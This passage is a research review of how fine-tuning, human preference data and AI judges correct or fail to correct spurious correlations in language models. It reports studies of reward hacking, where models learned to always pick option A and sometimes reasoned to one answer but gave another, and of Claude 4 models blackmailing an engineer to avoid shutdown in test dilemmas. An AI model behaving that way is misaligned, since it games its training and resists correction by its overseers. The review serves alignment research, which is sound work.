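Some intended features are easier to extract from larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 pretrained models to detect false statements, sycophancy, harmful requests and similar properties. They built the examples in pairs that differed only in the part that determined the label, so the probes could not rely on most incidental cues. They measured a probe's error as 1 − AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

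With a million labels, the error for false statements fell from 0.18 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 in one with 72 billion. Wu and Wei calculated that a probe needed 8,200 labels on the smallest model, but only 240 on the largest, to get halfway from guessing to the lowest error possible with that model. Across the family, the number of labels needed was roughly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, so a model four times as large needed about half as many.

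A probe that learns from fewer labels has a lower MDL, so these results suggest that the intended features in the earlier experiments would be more extractable in a current model. But the choice between two features depends on their relative extractability. Wu and Wei did not measure spurious features, which may also become easier to extract. The experiments on feature strength give a partial answer: in a 27-billion-parameter model, all the safety-related features became stronger relative to the others under fine-tuning. The change was large for harmful advice and smaller for the rest, and most of these features remained weak. Naming the feature in the instruction worked well at this size, even for lying.

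Tests with reinforcement learning suggest that model size helps in some model families but is not enough. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained ten models with up to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice maths questions in which the correct answer was always option A. An automatic check rewarded correct answers, so solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward.

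When the researchers shuffled the options, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about what guessing would give. The same model got about 67% when trained on shuffled options. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. But Llama 3.1 8B learned the spurious rule, choosing A 94% of the time and scoring 31%, even though it could use the intended feature well enough to reach 82% when trained on shuffled options.

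The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. A judge model judged that in 66% of cases, the reasoning of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, found this mismatch in 19% of cases. In one case, the model worked out that the answer was 2, which was option D, and then answered A.

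Extractability alone may not explain why some models resisted the shortcut. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and learns from the differences between their rewards. If a model already solves a question every time, all its answers get the same reward, so the rewards for that question provide no training signal. The stronger Qwen models may have made too few mistakes for the shortcut to increase their reward much. If so, a model's ability at the start of fine-tuning matters separately from how easily it could learn to detect the feature.

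Pretraining can also determine which feature a model relies on when neither is clearly spurious. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Each model scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version scored "Love" highest.

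Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the word probabilities of the pretrained models, and found it again when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. In the chat models, the gap between the two families generally grew with model size. This result is closer to the original question than the experiments with labels, because it concerns the stage where a model learns from preferences. However, a preference for freedom over love is not a mistake that counterexamples could correct. The result shows that pretraining influences what a reward model learns where the preference data does not settle it.

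Current models also learn spurious features from very small parts of their fine-tuning data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", could reply that this was incorrect and then give 13 as the correct answer. They traced a similar fault in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to about 250 of its roughly 940,000 supervised examples. These examples reject questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, because it had learned to respond to the form of the question rather than to whether the claim was true.

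When Murray and colleagues added examples that accepted true claims in the same form, the model rejected fewer true claims but still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. The 250 examples made up less than 0.03% of the data, which fits the finding that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data. However, the model had learned this correlation during fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show how many examples it would take to correct a correlation learned in pretraining.

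### What the views predict

The hopeful view predicts that a few balanced examples are enough whenever the intended feature is highly extractable. The "film" and rating tasks fit this prediction, but it doesn't extend to counting spaces, much as last-layer retraining worked poorly without features from pretraining. The hopeful view also predicts that most of GPT-2's errors on prompts with only the intended feature would disappear if the training data included a few such prompts. Cruz and colleagues' experiment could easily be extended to test this.

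Those who think fine-tuning leaves the pretrained mechanism in place would expect the model to learn the narrowest correction that fits the fine-tuning data, such as "write positive text only if both features are present", which keeps the response to the spurious feature and adds a condition. On this view, adding the missing prompts would fix the tested combinations, but the spurious feature would affect the output again in prompts with a new format.

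If fine-tuning can instead change internal features, training should be able to raise a feature's extractability. A model first trained to count spaces should then need far fewer counterexamples to rely on the space count rather than the hyphen. Lovering and colleagues suggested a similar test, in which the model is first trained on grammar, to find out whether extractability causes the model's choice of feature.

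The ranking of features gives a reason to distrust preference data, because qualities that people want to reward, such as truthfulness, are hard to extract, while tone and style are easier to extract and often accompany them. If the number of counterexamples matters rather than their share, collecting more preferences of the same kind should help, because it also adds counterexamples. Moya and colleagues' theorem about unlimited data implies that it would not. However, the theorem assumes that fine-tuning changes the feature weights only slightly, whereas the classifiers were trained until they were confident, on labels that followed the intended feature in every counterexample. Which of these conditions is closer to RLHF probably depends on how long developers train and how consistently people choose.

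The effect of instructions supports the view that people should give feedback on concepts. When the data contained no counterexamples, a sentence naming the intended feature often changed what the model learned. Adding more labels of the same kind, however many, could not be relied on to do this. But the experiments used a classifier whose task was to report that feature, and they kept the instruction in place. A developer who wants a chatbot to be truthful in every conversation would need the effect to last when the instruction is absent.

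## How many human judgements are needed

Kirk and Krueger were also unsure whether people could supply enough feedback to correct a spurious correlation. The amount of data needed varied in earlier experiments. A few hundred correct examples repaired a version of GPT-4o that had recently learned to misbehave, while a gender bias in an image network took about 512 to 4,096 images to fade. In both cases the researchers already had correct answers, so they did not need people to judge the model's output. Such judgements are slower to collect, and past projects suggest how many judgements developers can realistically collect.

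### What past projects collected

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two very short video clips was better. Each answer took three to five seconds. After 700 answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People chose the best of four continuations of a text. The model learned a cheerful or descriptive style from 5,000 choices, and training on 20,000 was hardly better. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data because pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labels, which fits the hopeful view.

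Later projects aimed at broader skills. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a large model on 1,000 carefully chosen answers without using any preference data.

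| Project | Human data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Small networks without pretraining |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 5,000 choices for style, 60,000 for summaries | GPT-2, 0.8 billion parameters |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Up to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 13,000 prompts with written answers, 33,000 with ranked answers | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters |
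| Zhou and colleagues, 2023 | 1,000 prompts with answers | LLaMa, 65 billion parameters |

Most of the LIMA examples came from internet forums, and Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the format of its answers. That would explain why 1,000 examples were enough, but it would also mean that fine-tuning on them changed little besides the format.

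### Who supplies the judgements now

AI judges have since taken over much of this work. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase common in AI-written text, examines 360,000 pairs from four open preference datasets. AI judges rated about 92% of them, with GPT-4 rating the 61,000 pairs in one dataset and GPT-4o the 270,000 in another. People judged the other two datasets, which contributed 7,000 and 22,000 pairs. This share is only a rough guide to the field, because four datasets are a small sample and the counts for the human-judged datasets leave out ties and part of the larger one.

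*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, combined two kinds of preference pair that need no human judge. A GPT model chose the better answer in one kind, and in the other a stronger model's answer was preferred by rule to a weaker model's. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human and AI-made training data, used a Qwen model to judge about 216,000 pairs, with 32 votes on each. That is nearly seven million votes, more than 100 times the number of comparisons Stiennon and colleagues collected from people.

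### A general improvement can leave a correlation in place

The sizes in the table are what it took to make a model generally more helpful, but removing a particular spurious correlation is a different task. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and on a test of truthfulness the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. One of them, Winogender, checks whether a model uses gender stereotypes about occupations to decide whom a pronoun refers to. A model could easily pick up this spurious correlation in pretraining, and tens of thousands of human-labelled prompts did not measurably reduce it. The contractors worked on ordinary requests, such as for stories and ideas, so their data probably contained few counterexamples.

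A shortage of counterexamples cannot easily explain the summarisation results. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then tested whether their reward model scored the new version higher. It did 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred the new version (84.1%). When the edit also made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The training data very probably included thousands of counterexamples, pairs in which the shorter summary won. But if longer summaries won more often, the reward model could still learn to favour length, as in the example of quality and length.

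More of the same data would probably have helped only slowly. Between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. This accuracy is an average over all pairs, so it could rise without any change in how the model treats short summaries.

Labelers can also teach a model a shortcut that they use themselves. Ziegler and colleagues' summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text. The researchers had told labelers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some seem to have checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy.

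### What one comparison can tell

Labelling mistakes reduce the one bit of information that a choice between two answers can carry. If both answers are equally likely to win and a label is right with probability q, independently of the pair, the information in bits is:

information = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A comparison label that is right 75% of the time gives 1 − 0.31 − 0.50 = 0.19 bits of information, so it takes about five of them to learn as much as from one perfect label.

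Even so, the number of bits required is rarely why correction takes a lot of data. Suppose the only question is whether people care about quality or length, and they judge pairs in which the better answer is shorter. If labels are right 75% of the time, each label for the better answer triples the odds in favour of quality, and each label for the longer one divides them by three. On average, ten labels leave a surplus of five for quality, which turns even odds into 3⁵ = 243 to 1. An ideal reasoner would therefore need about ten counterexamples. A neural network needs more because its output can depend on many other features, and training changes them all at once.

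An ordinary pair, in which the better answer is also the longer one, contributes nothing to this question, however carefully someone labels it. The expensive part is finding the counterexamples. If a model needs 200 of them and they make up 1% of randomly chosen pairs, then:

labels needed = 200 / 0.01 = 20,000

Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers spent thousands of hours producing their data. If that means 2,000 hours, each comparison took just under two minutes. At two minutes each, 20,000 random comparisons would take 667 hours, while 200 chosen counterexamples would take less than seven hours.

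In practice, targeted collection takes more judgements than this. A program can find pairs that differ in length, but a person has to judge which answer is better to establish whether a pair is a counterexample. If half the candidates are counterexamples, people must judge 400 pairs to find 200. They could also make counterexamples by editing a summary to be both shorter and better.

The calculation also assumes that the number of counterexamples matters, rather than their share of the data. In the experiments with GPT-2, the required share ranged from none to half. If a model needs 5% counterexamples and the dataset has 20,000 random pairs, of which the usual 1% are counterexamples, adding about 840 more is enough. With 300,000 pairs, it would take about 12,600. A developer with a large AI-judged dataset might do better to give the counterexamples more weight in training, or to leave out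 some ordinary pairs.

### Letting the model choose what to label

If nobody knows which feature is spurious, a model's uncertainty can help find counterexamples. This is a form of active learning, in which the model influences which examples people label. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, fine-tuned a pretrained image network on 40 labelled images from Waterbirds. In each round, they then looked up the labels of the five training images the model was least confident about, added them to the labelled set and retrained, until they had added 320 images. For comparison, they also added images chosen at random instead of by uncertainty.

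They ran the same procedure on three other datasets. In one, the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a person, and the spurious features are trees and buildings. They used the other two, wildlife photographs from new camera locations and product reviews by new reviewers, to test how models handle changes in the data more generally.

| Dataset | Labels at start | Labels added | Gain in accuracy over random choice | Reduction in labels for equal accuracy |
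|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40 | 320 | 11 points | 5 times |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | 1,456 | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| People, trees and buildings | 40 | 320 | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Product reviews | 10 | 90 | 1 point | 1.3 times |

In Waterbirds, most of the gain came from images of birds on the wrong background, which the network had picked far more often than chance. In a smaller trial, with 32 initial labels and 64 more added later, average accuracy was 86% with active learning and 70% with random choice. Networks without pretraining gained nothing and sometimes did worse.

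The two-feature example suggests why. When bird and background point to the same answer, the log-odds are 2.2 + 2.9 = 5.1, and the model is 99% confident. When they conflict, the log-odds are only 0.7 in favour of the background, and confidence drops to 67%. Choosing the images the model is least confident about would therefore select the conflicts. But the example assumes that the network misidentifies one bird in ten, so about two thirds of these conflicts would be misidentified birds on their usual background. If it misidentified only one in a hundred, 84% of the conflicts would be real counterexamples. Pretraining may help because it makes the network better at recognising the intended feature.

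This evidence comes from existing labels, mostly for images, and the gains were measured in model outputs. Tamkin and colleagues saw no benefit from active learning on tissue images or satellite photographs, which differ greatly from the pretraining images. They also note that active learning needs fairly accurate labels and cannot find a counterexample that is missing from the pool.

The evidence for active learning for preferences is weaker. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with spurious features. In some, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward stopping anywhere.

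The method keeps a ranked list of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the list would be most informative for the reward model, then collects comparisons until it has found that place. About five comparisons can place a recording among 30 others, which implies a preference between it and each of them. These implied preferences contain no new information, but they give the reward model more pairs to train on.

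On the four easier tasks, every method had a budget of 300 human answers. The new method had the highest average score on five of the six tasks, but its advantage over ordinary preference learning was statistically convincing on only one (p = 0.01). In a separate set of 25 runs, the new method failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times (p = 0.08). Ordinary preference learning still failed in some runs with 900 random comparisons, and needed 1,500 to match the new method's consistency. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, because their method started with 150 comparisons. But the ranking used another 150, so ordinary preference learning needed five times as many human answers.

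Two other ways of choosing informative pairs did no better than random choice in most of these tasks. Christiano and colleagues similarly found that choosing pairs on which several reward models disagreed worked worse than random choice in some tasks. None of these reward models was pretrained, so given the Waterbirds results, these experiments may underestimate how much active learning could help a language model.

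### Choosing ties

Ties can also differ in how much they help. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues asked which ones to add when the budget is fixed. A tie corrects a model more if the model strongly prefers one of the two answers. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected reduction in reliance on spurious features is proportional to:

m tanh(m/2)

Here m is the margin between the two scores. A tie with a margin of 2 is then worth about 76 times as much as one with a margin of 0.2. This leads to a simple procedure:

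1. Train the model on the ordinary comparisons alone.
2. Make a pool of ties by copying winning answers and changing only their spurious features.
3. Score both answers in each tie with the trained model, and keep the ties with the largest margins.
4. Start again from the original model and train it on the ordinary comparisons and the chosen ties together.

The researchers tested this with a small Llama model, 5,000 comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was a new version of the hotel comparison. For the other, the researchers took pairs of safe and unsafe answers and added blue diamond emojis, usually more to the safe answer.

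| Task and test | 500 random ties | 500 chosen ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlation reversed | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlation removed | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation reversed | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the model scored only 30.5% on hotels with the correlation reversed. It did better with 300 chosen ties than with 750 random ones. The correction was less complete in the emoji experiment, where the model still did worse with the correlation reversed than with it removed, even after training on all the ties. In a single run with a larger Qwen model, 500 chosen ties raised accuracy on reversed hotels to 63%, compared with 27% for random ties.

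Starting again from the original model was important. When Moya and colleagues continued training the model that had already learned the correlation, all 2,000 ties raised its accuracy on reversed hotels to only 80.2%. The average squared margin between hotels that differed only in irrelevant details fell from 27.4 to 0.5 with a fresh start but rose to 32.8 with continued training. Margins tend to grow with longer training, so the rise does not necessarily mean that the irrelevant details mattered more relative to the others. Still, continued training improved the model's answers but left its scores highly sensitive to those details. A spurious correlation from pretraining usually has to be corrected by continued training, the less effective option, because developers can rarely afford to repeat pretraining.

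This mainly saves computation, because a program made all the ties without human judgement. Making them required knowing which features were spurious. The same idea could save human effort if people had to confirm that each pair was really a tie. A developer could score 2,000 candidates automatically and ask people to check only the 500 with the largest margins.

### Disagreement and expert time

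Simple judgements cost little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 they spent on computing. Judgements that require skill cost much more. If experts charged $100 an hour and took two minutes per comparison, 20,000 judgements would cost about $67,000, and 200 would cost less than $700.

Collecting judgements also takes work beyond the hours of labelling. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their agreement with the researchers. They did this because labellers in the earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. When choosing among four continuations by sentiment, researchers and labellers in that earlier project agreed only 38%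 of the time, though the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time.

With the closer supervision, labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Agreement of this kind is not the same as accuracy. If two people make independent mistakes and are each right with probability a, they agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)²

If two people make mistakes independently, 75% agreement implies that each is right about 85% of the time. A label then carries 0.4 bits of information, rather than the 0.19 bits it would carry if each were right 75% of the time. But if people make the same mistakes, they can agree often and still be wrong.

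Having several people judge the same pair reduces errors when their mistakes are independent. If three people are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. Judging three new pairs is usually a better use of effort than judging one ordinary pair three times, but it may be worth having several people judge a rare counterexample. Repeated judgements may be especially useful in active learning, because the pairs that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. If all the judges share a mistake, such as trusting any summary made of copied sentences, a majority vote makes that mistake more consistent instead of correcting it.

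### AI judges as a substitute

On average, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement of 78% to 82% between people and 78% to 79% between people and GPT-4. *Human or Synthetic?* reports a similar result for a newer judge.

Both tests used only 50 pairs (in *Human or Synthetic?*, 50 for each of two tasks). Average agreement is also a poor measure of how a judge treats counterexamples. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of ordinary pairs but is wrong about every counterexample to some correlation. If counterexamples make up 1% of pairs, its overall agreement is still 79.2%, and a random sample of 50 pairs has a 60% chance of containing no counterexamples.

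There are signs that AI judges have biases of this kind. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on the 1,000 general LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 maths problems. The maths model was much better at maths, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answers to maths questions more often, even though many of them were wrong. GPT-4o was probably rewarding the style of a helpful assistant, which the LIMA data teaches. However, the judging prompt came from LIMA and was not specific to maths, so a stricter prompt might have given a different result.

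*CASTLE* (2026), a paper on training search systems, cites evidence that AI judges favour answers from models with the same architecture as their own. Preference data can also be biased before anyone judges it. In the unfiltered Olmo 3 data, there was a length bias both in the pairs that a GPT model had judged and in those that came from the rule about stronger and weaker models. The developers found that controlling for length in DPO made later reinforcement learning more reliable.

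*Human or Synthetic?* collects 32 votes per pair from the same judge, which reduces random variation but does not remove any consistent bias. A judge with similar pretraining to the model it is supposed to correct may rely on the same spurious correlation, and its labels would then reinforce that correlation.

Extending human feedback with AI judges is therefore safest when people have already identified the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models with counterexamples from GPT-4o, and needed only about 300 human judgements per feature to check the result. Without that check, they could have missed the overcorrection for lists and flattery.

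### Correlations that nobody has noticed

The estimate of 200 labels applies only to a correlation that someone has noticed. Collecting pairs at random is inefficient for any one correlation, but it works on all of them at once. If each correlation has counterexamples in 1% of pairs, 20,000 random comparisons contain about 200 counterexamples to each, including those that nobody suspects. Targeted collection would use the same 20,000 labels on 100 known correlations and might do nothing about the rest.

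Many correlations will have far fewer counterexamples than that. If only one pair in 10,000 is a counterexample, collecting 200 would take two million random comparisons, far more than any of the human datasets above contains. AI judges could make that many comparisons, but they are least trustworthy when nobody knows which bias to check for.

Noticing a correlation takes fewer judgements than correcting it without knowing what it is. If 1% of pairs contain a counterexample, a random sample of about 300 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one. A reviewer may not recognise a pattern from a single odd mistake, so in practice it would take several times as many pairs. Active learning can shorten the search. In the product reviews, Tamkin and colleagues' network selected rare kinds of product for labelling more often, although nothing in its data marked them as different. A reviewer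 could look for a common feature among the selected examples and then collect the remaining counterexamples deliberately.

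## Whether the correction holds in new situations and under further training

After fine-tuning, a model will usually still encode the spurious feature. This matters only if the feature can influence the answers again. Suppose that, in the two-feature example, fine-tuning keeps the old weight on the background and adds a correction with the switch c. For a waterbird on land, this gives:

log-odds = 2.2 − 2.9 (1 − c)

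On images like the fine-tuning data, the correction's strength, c, is 1, and the model gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%. At c = 0.5, the probability is 68%, and the answer changes once c is below 0.24. The correction can therefore lose three quarters of its strength before accuracy drops. Recording the model's confidence would reveal the loss sooner.

One way to test whether the correction lasts is to try inputs far from the feedback data. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a network that recognises forks to illustrate how much such distances vary.

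Most tests of language models are only slightly out of distribution, much like a new fork of a familiar design. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table, is much further from the training data.

The other way to test the correction is to train the model further on unrelated data and then repeat the original test. In a linear model, this training doesn't weaken the correction because examples without the feature leave its weight unchanged, as with the grey backgrounds. In a real network, all inputs share the same parameters, so training on one subject can weaken a correction on another.

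### The compression argument

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour because the pretraining data is so much larger than the fine-tuning data. As with minimum description length, better predictions let text be encoded in fewer bits, so learning to predict text amounts to learning to compress it. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset.

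Their theorem concerns a model fitted to a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a much smaller third dataset that disturbs the fit. As the third dataset grows, the fit to the other two changes at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. Up to a constant factor:

size of pretraining data × change in its fit = size of alignment data × change in its fit

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, further training changes the model's fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. In the same way, when two springs are joined end to end, the same force stretches the softer one more.

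The theorem's main weakness is that it ignores the order of training, treating the model as if it had learned from all three datasets at once. Suppose pretraining contained a million answers to one kind of question, and fine-tuning added a thousand better ones. A model fitted to all of them together would give the better kind of answer about 0.1% of the time. In practice, a thousand examples can change the style of most of a model's answers, as they did for LIMA, because the latest training has more influence.

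The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues call their choice of distribution the main theoretical limitation. They also make a slip in their definitions. They measure fit as a constant minus the compressed length per token, so a rise should mean better compression, but they interpret it as a loss.

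The experiments are more informative. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets and saved three versions during each run. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the smallest difference was only 0.0002. For Llama 2 7B on a dataset of general instructions, the loss was 0.167 going from the third version back to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. The two directions used different target answers, so a lower loss may only mean that the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

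In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews positively, using 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and then trained them on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Models with more positive training started out more positive, but they became negative faster in the second round and ended up more negative. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model settling near its pretrained behaviour. They saw a similar pattern with safe and unsafe answers. With reviews, they also saw it when they used DPO for the second round or trained on the negative examples first.

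Ordinary learning from negative reviews would explain the decline, but not why more positive training led to a worse result. The slowdown is weaker evidence, because a model that already writes negative reviews cannot become much more negative.

The initial drop was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of a small model that had more pretraining (up to 3 trillion tokens). If these trends continue, corrections will be less durable in larger models and models pretrained on more text.

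The second round of data in these experiments contradicted the first, so the experiments do not show what unrelated training does. Ji and colleagues cite other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safety training. Gupta and colleagues found that cue-following increased after RLVR. This finding is more relevant to spurious correlations, because RLVR does not reward a model for following cues.

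### Which training data carried over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how far corrections extend in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas where they worked on their own with tools. In one dilemma, the model could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown.

Kutasov and colleagues think the model took such prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in science fiction. If so, it was relying on a correlation that holds in fiction but should not guide its actions, and this is one of the few tests of a spurious correlation from pretraining. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Part of its earlier safety training may have applied only to the character named Claude, like a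 correction that stops working when c is 0.

They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three dilemmas:

| Additional training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
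| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it in a chat, without tools. Although this data is very different from the test, training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall on an automated assessment covering many other situations. Training the model simply to behave well in similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on that assessment.

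A released model shows the same pattern. Anthropic included such dilemmas in the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

The quality of the reasoning in the advice data seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of situations. Claude wrote the answers and then revised each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave. Without that revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no additional training and much worse than the 3% from training on dilemmas that were more like the test but had good reasoning.

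Training on documents also helped, even though they were not conversations. In one experiment, a large set of texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. But that round rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test of durability than training on unrelated tasks such as programming. Kutasov and colleagues used text written by models, not human preferences, and tested only outputs.

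Seven months later, in December, Lindsey (2026) gave a less optimistic assessment of Anthropic's training in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement in a statement of research priorities, not an experimental result.

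The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets to find their best ones. Their first attempt helped only a little, even in situations much like the training data.

### Starting during pretraining

If a correction is hard to establish after pretraining, developers could introduce it earlier. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this on models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of training text. Their best method has four steps:

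1. Score each sentence of the training text, for example with a classifier that recognises toxic comments.
2. Put a "good" marker in front of sentences that score well enough and a "bad" marker in front of the others.
3. Train the model on the marked text in the ordinary way.
4. When using the model, begin its output with the "good" marker.

The average toxicity score of the model's text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. To compare using marked text throughout pretraining with fine-tuning, Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that were halfway or nine tenths of the way through pretraining and trained them on marked text for the rest. In one task, the models had to avoid producing personal information such as email addresses. The model trained on marked text throughout produced 1.3 pieces per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 for the model that had it for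 the last half and 2.3 for the model that had it for the last tenth.

These figures do not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity, because the model trained on marked text throughout received two or ten times as much feedback. A fairer test would give every model the same number of marked sentences, either early or late in training. The feedback was also only partly human. A classifier trained on human ratings scored toxicity, while software that looks for names, addresses and similar patterns scored personal information. The fine-tuning was supervised because reinforcement learning had not given competitive results.

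In a blog post also called *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, the researchers suggest that learning good behaviour is easier than forgetting bad behaviour. They call this the Fresh Start Hypothesis and acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it. The hypothesis fits Moya and colleagues' later finding that ties correct a model much better when training restarts from the original model.

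Even when trained from scratch, the model learned from both wanted and unwanted sentences, and it learned which marker goes with each. The marker therefore works like a deliberate version of the switch c, and the model can still encode everything that people would not want it to write.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a larger experiment on how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well or badly. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions below, but not the second:

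| Pretraining data | Bad choices, covered situations | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then went through the same fine-tuning, with 2.15 million conversations for SFT and 270,000 preference pairs for DPO, more than four times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues collected from people. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time on the first group of questions. The model also trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did so 9% of the time.

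The effects of pretraining therefore survived a large amount of fine-tuning. But the safety examples in the fine-tuning data were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the test covered behaviors such as deception and seeking power. The data probably contained few relevant counterexamples, so the result doesn't show that targeted fine-tuning would fail.

Tice and colleagues also found that adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. By then the model had already learned from nearly all the ordinary text, so training from scratch was not necessary. The full set of documents about well-behaved AIs still came to 5.5 billion tokens, which is far more than people could write and more than 1,800 times as much as the advice data for Claude.

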